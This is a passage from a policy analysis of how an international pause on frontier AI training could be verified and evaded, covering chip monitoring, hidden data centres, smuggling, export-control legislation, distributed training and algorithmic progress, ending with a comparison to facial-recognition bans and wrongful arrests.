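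Some chips already have security features that can prove which model is running, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists serious limits. Users have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, who manage the secret keys. The features give little protection against a sophisticated physical attack and are usually unsuitable for the largest models. A Chinese inspector has little reason to trust keys that an American company controls, so these features would be more useful for domestic regulation than for checks between rival countries.

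If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator can switch the chips off and the inspectors can check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort, and they think monitoring known chips is a solvable problem because this option exists. Shutdown is also the most disruptive check, because customers lose the service the chips provided.

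### Telling training from inference

MIRI points out that most chips that can run AI can also train it, so inspectors cannot tell from the hardware alone whether chips are being used for training. They can look at the traffic between chips instead. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange corrections to its numbers. In inference, a fairly small group of chips can hold the whole model and only has to receive questions and send back answers.

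Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to limit that traffic. Engineers could connect 128 chips to each other with fast links and give the group only a slow link to the outside. If a model has a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, a full set of corrections is a terabyte and would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. A page of text would take less than a thousandth of a second. Because chips in an ordinary training run exchange corrections every few seconds, the limit would cripple training, but chatbot users would barely notice it.

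Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes. But the limit would hamper services that send a lot of data, such as video generation. Developers are also working on training methods that need less communication, for reasons unrelated to cheating.

Power use is a weaker guide. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify training from power readings alone if a government was trying to disguise it. Inspectors would have a better chance if they could see the operator's code for a while, because they could then learn the power pattern each kind of work produces on that equipment.

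Another option is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a new version of a model before anyone could copy all of it elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that this measure, or any one of several similar ones, would probably make training infeasible with current methods. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI greatly sped up their research. Nobody has yet demonstrated checks that meet the essay's standard.

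Training and inference are also hard to separate in reinforcement learning, which uses both. A developer could have a model attempt practice problems on monitored chips, smuggle out the results, and train on them at a hidden site. The monitored chips would run only inference. Re-running the work therefore has to establish that the chips send out approved answers and almost nothing else.

### Should inspectors allow any training?

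The simplest rule for inspectors to check would be one that allows only inference with approved models. They would not have to judge whether a training run was small enough or safe enough, because any training would be a breach. But the rule would also ban a hospital from training a small model to read scans, and would ban much of the research meant to make AI safer.

Permitted training is harder to check than the use of an approved model. To repeat one answer from a chatbot, inspectors need the approved model and the text that went into it. To repeat one stage of a training run, they need the partly trained model from that point, the data that came next and the training code, which together can fill many terabytes. They would also see methods that the developer wants to keep secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also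 require inspectors to confirm that each medium-sized run used only approved methods. A new method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

*A system overview* raises a different objection to the simple rule. A check that only separates training from inference would not show which model was running or what it was for. If governments want to stop approved models from doing AI research, for instance, they need records detailed enough to identify each piece of work. The draft therefore calls for evidence on every calculation a model makes, and asks readers whether this is trying to do too much.

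AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a less demanding way to control research. Inspectors would audit jobs to check whether they are capabilities research, starting with those that use the most compute. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision and forbid the agents to start training runs. The audits would require judgement about each job and raise the same problems of definition that Dean and Larsen met in their plan for American companies.

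An inference-only rule looks better for a pause that has to begin soon, because checking it requires disclosing fewer secrets and making fewer judgements. It would be hard to sustain for years, though, because doctors, scientists and robotics companies would be waiting for new models. Governments could start with this rule and then allow particular kinds of training as reliable checks for each became available.

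How soon these checks could be ready depends on how much access inspectors have. Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of development, but that physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a research group at Oxford, concluded that countries could check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware in data centres and build a data centre that both sides had verified.

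Engineers have begun to test parts of such a system. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026) says the company is building a pilot that uses network taps and re-runs computations, on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish the results, including failures. Amodo sells engineering in this field, so it has an interest in sounding hopeful, but even its account describes work on racks rather than whole data centres.

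### Finding chips outside the system

Most existing chips would be monitored because their owners declared them when the agreement began, and inspectors would have to look for the rest. If governments also kept control of new chips, undeclared chips would be a problem mainly at the start of the pause, because a hidden site could not expand or replace broken hardware.

MIRI's researchers argue that existing chips matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster large enough to break the pause is just as dangerous however many chips the rest of the world buys.

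#### Paper trails

In the best public count, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and to owners it could not identify.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. In separate work, Epoch AI looked for large data centres in public sources, then used building permits, company documents and satellite pictures to confirm the details. The sites it found hold about 15 per cent of the chips. This is a poor measure of what governments could find, because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and had no power to demand answers. A government could require companies to report every location and punish those that lied.

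Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster could be much smaller, since the unidentified chips probably belong to many owners.

#### Satellites and power bills

Physical searches rely mainly on heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, almost all of which becomes heat that the building has to remove. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary buildings.

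| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling | Chance of detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | Good, if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Close to none |

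The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open-source study by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that identifies data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this does not show smaller sites are undetectable, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public research describes. Newer chips also do more computing per watt than the H100, so a 10-megawatt site built today could hold well over 10,000 H100-equivalents.

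Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre, unlike an office, draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. A 10-megawatt load would therefore justify a visit but wouldn't prove a breach. Investigators looking for loads of about 0.1 megawatts would find millions of ordinary commercial customers.

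These estimates all assume that nobody is hiding the site. A government could hide one by putting the chips inside an existing industrial plant and using its power supply and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They add that what deliberate concealment could achieve is very uncertain and needs more study.

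The detection limits matter more for bans with lower compute thresholds. A developer would need about 110,000 H100s to break a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP within nine months, and satellites have a fair chance of finding a site that large. Breaking MIRI's ban would take only about 110 H100s, far too few for a satellite to detect.

#### People who know

For a small site, an informant may be more useful than a satellite, because somebody has to install the chips, pay for the power and write the training code. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and note that other agreements have used them. But a smaller project employs fewer people, and a government can choose all of them for their loyalty.

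MIRI's agreement would also restrict research, and its inspectors would monitor people as well as machines. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If many of them suddenly left their jobs or stopped publishing, foreign intelligence services might notice. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

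### When rivals inspect each other

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out each task properly. They do not explain how the United States and China would each know that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which could block an agreement long before technical problems did.

Inspectors could use their access to spy. A frontier data centre holds model weights worth billions of dollars, unpublished research, customers' private messages and perhaps military work. *A system overview* assumes that the operator wants to cheat, the inspecting country wants to steal secrets, and each has the world's best hackers. In its design, neither side has to trust the other's chips. Confidential data stays on the site, and inspectors receive only the answers that both sides agreed to release.

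The design still relies on guards, cameras and people from both countries checking cables. The equipment is meant to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, because companies would more readily accept a cheap system.

False alarms could also damage an agreement. A mismatch between a calculation and its fingerprint might be evidence of cheating, but a software error or a cosmic ray can also cause one. If inspectors ran a million checks a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce one false alarm a day on average. An inspecting country would soon wreck the agreement if it treated every alarm as a violation, but if it dismissed them all, a country that cheated could always blame a malfunction. The draft suggests that both sides study the usual errors in advance and agree on steps for revealing more information until they know the cause.

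Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops at detection and does not cover how governments should respond to a proven violation. A country will be tempted to cheat if the expected gain is larger than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose a government thinks a secret model would be worth $100 billion, and inspectors have an even chance of finding it. The penalty would have to be more than $200 billion. Better detection would allow a lighter penalty, but even perfect detection would not deter a country that faced no penalty at all.

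### Treaties and agencies

The United States and China would run MIRI's proposed agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. Each country would also keep using its own intelligence services to check compliance, so neither would depend on the council's findings alone. MIRI acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

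Its drafters argue that a narrower pause would not last. They think that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain only around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years, until the next country reached the frontier. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful about an American pause because they expect it to slow Chinese companies too.

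Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips and to the machines that make them. If a country broke the agreement, the council could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then try other ways of disrupting the project. The agreement does not say which breach would lead to which response. A two-member council is also weak when one member is accused, because the other can rely only on its own power and any allies it can find.

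Other proposals would create an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras. Chips suit this approach in some ways because they are also physical, scarce and hard to make. But the treaty behind most of these inspections, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept the same checks as other members. The United States and China are two of the five, and an AI agency would have to be strictest with them.

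Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for that part of the job. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory while Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. Amodo Design also points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Both show that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections. But missiles are easier to inspect than training runs, because a missile leaving a factory is large and obvious.

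MIRI's drafters accept that governments are not ready for their agreement. They propose starting with confidence-building steps, such as sharing information, and adding stricter controls later.

### What governments have done so far

No government has agreed to inspections of AI training. The closest the United States and China have come is a plan to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping's September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agree to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

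A recent AI mistake may have helped bring about the new AI dialogue channel between the US and China. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026) relays a CNN report that an American military analyst's AI chatbot wrongly linked a Chinese cargo ship to nuclear parts for Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship before a senior analyst stopped it. Neither government has publicly connected the incident with the channel.

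Two months later, the details of the channel were still vague. Huxiu reported that the two sides had not settled who would decide which incidents were serious enough to report, and that American officials had kept chip export controls off the agenda. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

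An incident channel could still be useful in a pause by giving a country that found a suspicious site a quick way to ask about it. But the channel would carry only what each side chose to report, so neither could use it to verify what the other said.

Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

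- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention a training pause, a compute threshold or chip monitoring. The third aim is the closest to verification, but it concerns how companies manage risk, which experts could check while training continued. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may give more detail on what the experts would be allowed to see.

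Burnham wants an international agreement before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This relies heavily on countries that have not yet agreed to anything. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

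## How could training escape a pause?

A company barred from training a model at home could build a data centre abroad, rent one over the internet, or move to a country that never joined the pause. It could also buy smuggled chips, spread the work over many small sites, or wait until better algorithms let it train the model within the legal limit.

Most of the evidence about these routes comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have had strong reasons to get the chips anyway.

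### Building abroad

A pause that covered only domestic data centres would be easy to escape, because large developers already build in other countries. OpenAI, for example, announced a very large site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Lawmakers can avoid this by forbidding American developers, and any firms they control, from training above the limit anywhere in the world. American sanctions on Iran already bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies in this way.

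The researchers could still resign and start a company elsewhere. But they would need tens of thousands of chips for a frontier run, and the United States could require buyers to report large training runs as a condition of each export licence. A new site of that size is also hard to hide from satellites or its power suppliers. It is less certain that the home government would act, because it may be slow to pursue its companies overseas if it thinks the pause is hurting its own industry.

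### Renting chips in another country

A developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre, send its code and data there, and get back a trained model. Renting is much quicker than building a data centre, and it resembles the way police get around a ban by having someone else run a search for them.

Chinese companies have trained models this way under the export controls. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data to use on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. That November, the newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. The intended user was INF Tech, a Shanghai company. The Financial Times reported that month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

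Such deals were generally legal, because export controls restrict who may receive a chip and the data centres belonged to companies outside China. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained about Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

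The owner of a data centre is best placed to notice a forbidden training run. They would notice a customer who wants 100,000 H100s for ten months, but that customer may sign the contract through a shell company. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would therefore require companies that rent out chips to check who their customers are.

American law does not yet go that far. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill, the Cloud Security Act, that would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The bill would give legal clarity to companies willing to report, but a company that suspects its largest customer would still have a financial reason not to report it.

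The AI Overwatch Act is stronger. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and it includes language aimed at Chinese firms that use advanced chips remotely in other countries. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the additions, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying he first signalled his support on 3 December.

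None of the three bills had become law by early December. The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) that a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that supports the bills, said the remaining hurdle was the White House. The White House did not comment.

To enforce a training pause, a remote-access rule would have to cover more than Chinese customers, because an American developer could also rent chips in Malaysia. The law would need to forbid anyone under the pause from doing large training runs, no matter who owns the chips, and require companies that rent out chips to ask whether a customer's run is banned.

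### A country that stays outside

If a country refuses to join a pause, a developer there breaks no law by training frontier models and has no reason to hide it. Other governments would easily learn of the training from chip imports, construction and the company's own announcements. They would then have to decide how much pressure to apply.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state by offering members security and access to AI infrastructure. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and this is the only one that would deny non-members cloud computing as well as chips and chipmaking machines.

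The third bill attached to the defence package, the MATCH Act, gives some idea of how hard that would be. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Faisal reports that negotiators have already softened the bill, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning the work as an earlier version did. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. A pause coalition would have to ask its members for similar sacrifices, possibly for decades.

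A smaller country would be much easier to cut off from AI chips than China, which makes some of its own. Under an embargo, the smaller country could keep using the chips it already had but could not replace them as they wore out. If it had bought heavily before the pause, the embargo would have little effect in the first years.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling matters because smuggled chips are missing from the records that monitoring depends on. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this Huang's first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times reports that Huang and Nvidia had denied any such smuggling until the Justice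 Department brought indictments in 2025.

Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). That wording does not rule out sales to customers Nvidia should have suspected but did not. Senators asked about one buyer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Huang said Nvidia was still investigating it.

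#### How many chips

Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), they estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its export controls that spring.

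The estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 is very wide, and whether they would be enough to break a pause depends on its threshold. The median is slightly above the roughly 110,000 H100s needed to exceed a 10²⁷ FLOP threshold within nine months, but the smuggled chips varied in speed and went to many buyers, so nobody had them all in one place. Even the lowest estimate is about nine times the number needed to exceed a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and about ninety times the number needed to exceed MIRI's limit.

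Criminal cases give smaller but firmer numbers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. That would buy about 5,000 H100s at MIRI's 2025 price. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion in servers. According to the indictment, they used dummy servers to deceive people checking that the real ones were still in Southeast Asia.

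More cases may follow. Federal investigators are examining whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

#### Tracking exported chips

The Chip Security Act, the other bill in the defence package, would require exporters to be able to verify where an advanced chip is after it leaves the United States. The Commerce Department could choose among methods including inspections, statements from the chips' owner, and a location signal from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking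 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia has since moved in that direction on its own. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

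Methods of checking for diverted chips differ a good deal in strength. A company that has diverted its chips can sign a false statement or prepare for an inspection it knows is coming. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act's March 2026 text requires only "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro indictment supports the point. The same text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

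Location tracking would not detect remote access. If a company in Shanghai used a chip in Jakarta, the signal would show only that the chip was in Jakarta, where it was allowed to be.

### How far export controls resemble a pause

Export controls allow some countries to have the chips and bar others. The United States loses some sales, but its own developers keep training, and the policy is meant to slow a rival. China has no reason to help enforce the controls, so its customs officers will not stop a shipment of Nvidia servers.

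A pause that included both countries would make chip smuggling harder in some ways and easier in others. Chinese police and inspectors would also be looking for hidden chips, and smugglers would lose their most obvious market. Much of the supply they draw on would move to monitored sites. Under export controls, by contrast, a company in Singapore can lawfully own thousands of chips that somebody may later divert.

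But the enforcing governments would also have to restrain themselves. American export controls are aimed at a competitor, whereas a pause would require the president to stop American companies from making products that might bring a great deal of money and military power. Export controls haven't tested whether a president would do that, but they show that a government can waver even when the rule binds someone else. The US government still considers sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and Nash describes documents showing that the administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies.

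The smuggling evidence is therefore most useful for judging a pause that China refuses to join, because such a pause would rely on much the same controls, agencies and borders. A joint pause would probably face less ordinary smuggling than this evidence suggests, and the evidence is almost no help in predicting cheating by the governments in charge.

### Training over many small sites

MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An evader could secretly gather thousands of chips, keep each group below the limit, and connect the groups over the internet. The agreement would prohibit the combined run, because its definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", but the violation would be hard to detect. An inspector who found one site would see a small and apparently lawful group of chips, and its owner could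 deny any link to the others.

The drafters anticipated this, so their definition also counts chips as one cluster if data can move between the machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Training normally needs far more than that, and over slow connections the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

Engineers have been reducing that need for reasons unrelated to evasion, such as using spare chips in different places. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) on machines spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model takes but above the level at which MIRI's agreement would require approval.

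MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) concluded that the draft had a gap. The paper reviewed research on distributed training and simulated networks with many small sites. MIRI then added a second limit to the definition of a covered cluster, which now also includes any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the total in 16 H100s.

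A memory limit helps because the chips at a site have to hold the model, or a large part of it, while they train it. Some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. An A100 can have the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but is only about a third as fast. The original speed limit would have allowed about 50 A100s at one unregistered site, while the memory limit allows 16.

According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and forces an evader to use five times as many sites. Both figures come from the simulation, which extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried. The blog post summarises a report that was not yet published, so readers could not check its assumptions. A new training method that needed less memory or communication could change the figures considerably. The new rule is still an improvement,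 because an extra limit cannot make evasion cheaper.

MIRI estimates that a secret network of this kind would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one to install and repair equipment. Some technicians might report the network, and the agreement would protect and reward those who did. Inspectors at one site might also find traces of its connections to others. MIRI adds that governments would find most existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for an evader to collect. It considers the network highly unlikely to stay secret.

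That conclusion is convincing for a frontier-scale model, but much less convincing for a small breach of MIRI's own ban. If 110 H100s are enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in nine months, seven sites with 16 H100s each could do it, provided the slow connections between them didn't slow the training. If they slowed it a lot, it might take a few dozen sites. A few trusted people could look after that many. Whether a secret run of that size would be dangerous depends on how good a model 10²⁴ FLOP can produce.

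### Better algorithms

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling for years as researchers improve model designs, training data and training methods, so a later developer can match an earlier model with a smaller training run. Using results from 2012 to 2023, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A 2025 Epoch AI paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found somewhat faster progress but called its results broadly consistent with earlier work.

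If a capability takes C FLOP to train today and the compute required halves every h months, then after t months it takes C × 2^(−t/h) FLOP. Suppose governments ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP because they think a model trained with that much compute would be dangerous. On the first day of the pause, an evader needs about 110,000 H100s to train such a model within nine months. If algorithms keep improving at the old rate, the number of H100s needed falls as follows.

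| Time since the pause began | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 34,000 H100s | 14,000 | 3,900 |
| 4 years | 10,000 | 1,700 | 140 |
| 6 years | 3,100 | 210 | 5 |

Well before the fourth year at the middle rate of algorithmic progress, the evader's site is too small for satellites to find reliably. Any improvement in algorithms also brings the dangerous model below the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold, so anyone could then train it legally unless governments lowered the threshold. Even MIRI's limit, a thousand times lower, would permit it after about six and a half years at the middle rate.

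Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for training falls. Inspectors could still watch known data centres and track new chips from the factory.

The table may exaggerate the problem because it assumes that a pause would not slow research, although researchers usually need chips to test ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. If so, developers limited to small experiments would find fewer improvements and gain less from them.

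A pause would not stop other gains. A developer could train a smaller model on the answers of a large one still in service, which is often a cheap way to copy some of the large model's ability.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the threshold in MIRI's ban would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about four and a half years. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so enforcers would then have to monitor the equipment of ordinary laboratories and small companies. Lowering the threshold can prolong a pause by several years, but not by decades unless something also slows algorithmic progress.

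### Restricting research

MIRI's agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Methods for training over slow connections would be an obvious candidate for the second prohibition, since they make it more practical to spread training across many sites. Few proposals go this far. Koopmanschap and Barten found only two that would monitor where researchers work, both by MIRI researchers.

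The restrictions could help a great deal even if they were imperfect. If they doubled the halving time from 8 months to 16, the model in the example would take about 13 years to fall below MIRI's limit instead of six and a half. The American Atomic Energy Act provides a precedent, since it treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government.

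Research on algorithms is much harder to separate from ordinary science than bomb design is. A paper on training models with less data might help a hospital with few patient records and also make a forbidden model cheaper to train. A criminal law would also need a clearer definition of forbidden work than the one Dean and Larsen struggled to write for an audit. MIRI describes its restrictions as narrowly targeted but says they may eventually expand.

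American courts would be another obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about limits on exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government can still restrict protected speech for a strong enough reason, and preventing a catastrophe might qualify. But the government would have to persuade judges that a particular paper or program would contribute to one.

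Regulators now learn how quickly algorithms are improving largely from published papers and released models. If researchers stopped publishing, regulators would have less information to set the threshold, and a secret project could keep improving its methods without regulators knowing.

The most serious objection to a research ban is that an authoritarian government could use the powers needed to enforce it against critics. Officials would have to ask scientists what they were working on, who employed them and perhaps what they discussed with colleagues. MIRI's drafters acknowledge that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the risk of such abuse is greater on the present course.

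## How much evasion can each kind of limit survive?

People can evade both kinds of limit by having somebody the rule doesn't cover do the forbidden work and pass back the result. Austin detectives did this when they sent photographs to Leander and got results from a department that Austin's ban did not bind. A developer would do the same on a far larger scale if it moved a forbidden training run to a country outside a pause.

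Evading a training ban takes far more work than borrowing a search. Leander already had a finished tool, so a search took little effort and cost almost nothing. To complete a banned 10²⁷ FLOP training run within nine months, a developer would have to build or rent a site with about 110,000 H100s, and any supplier, landlord or technician could report it. But the developer would have to succeed only once. A finished model fits on a few hard drives and runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, so its owner could then copy it and use it almost as quietly as police borrow searches.

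### Stopping most searches or every forbidden model

Suppose a city's police would run 1,000 facial recognition searches a year without a ban, and have other agencies run 50 a year for them under one. If every search is equally likely to harm somebody, the ban prevents 95 per cent of the harm. In Austin, the known searches that other agencies ran for its police were also a small fraction of what the police might have run at New York's rate.

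A training pause that stopped 95 per cent of forbidden runs could still fail completely if one forbidden model were enough to cause a catastrophe. If n developers try independently, each with probability p of success, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 developers and a 5 per cent chance each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the pause would probably fail. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, enforcers would have to cut each developer's chance of success to about a quarter of 1 per cent.

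For other values, the table shows the chance that no evader succeeds. These values are also illustrative, since nobody has measured how likely an evader is to succeed.

| Each developer's chance of success | 3 developers | 20 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.25% | 99% | 95% | 78% |

As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, more developers can try to build one, so enforcers have to lower each developer's chance of success to keep the overall risk from rising.

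By this reasoning, use bans seem able to survive some evasion and pauses very little. The reasoning relies on several assumptions about how harm happens, and some of them are weak.

### The harm from a single search

A ban that stops 95 per cent of face searches does not help a person whom police wrongly arrest after one of the others. Kimberlee Williams, of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Detectives thought the two women looked alike in photographs and did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland.

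US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, and she spent about six months in jail. CNN reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo had identified her using Clearview AI, and MPR News (2026) reports that they shared the result at Fargo's request. West Fargo's detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Fargo's police chief said commanders had not known about West Fargo's software and would not have allowed its use. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

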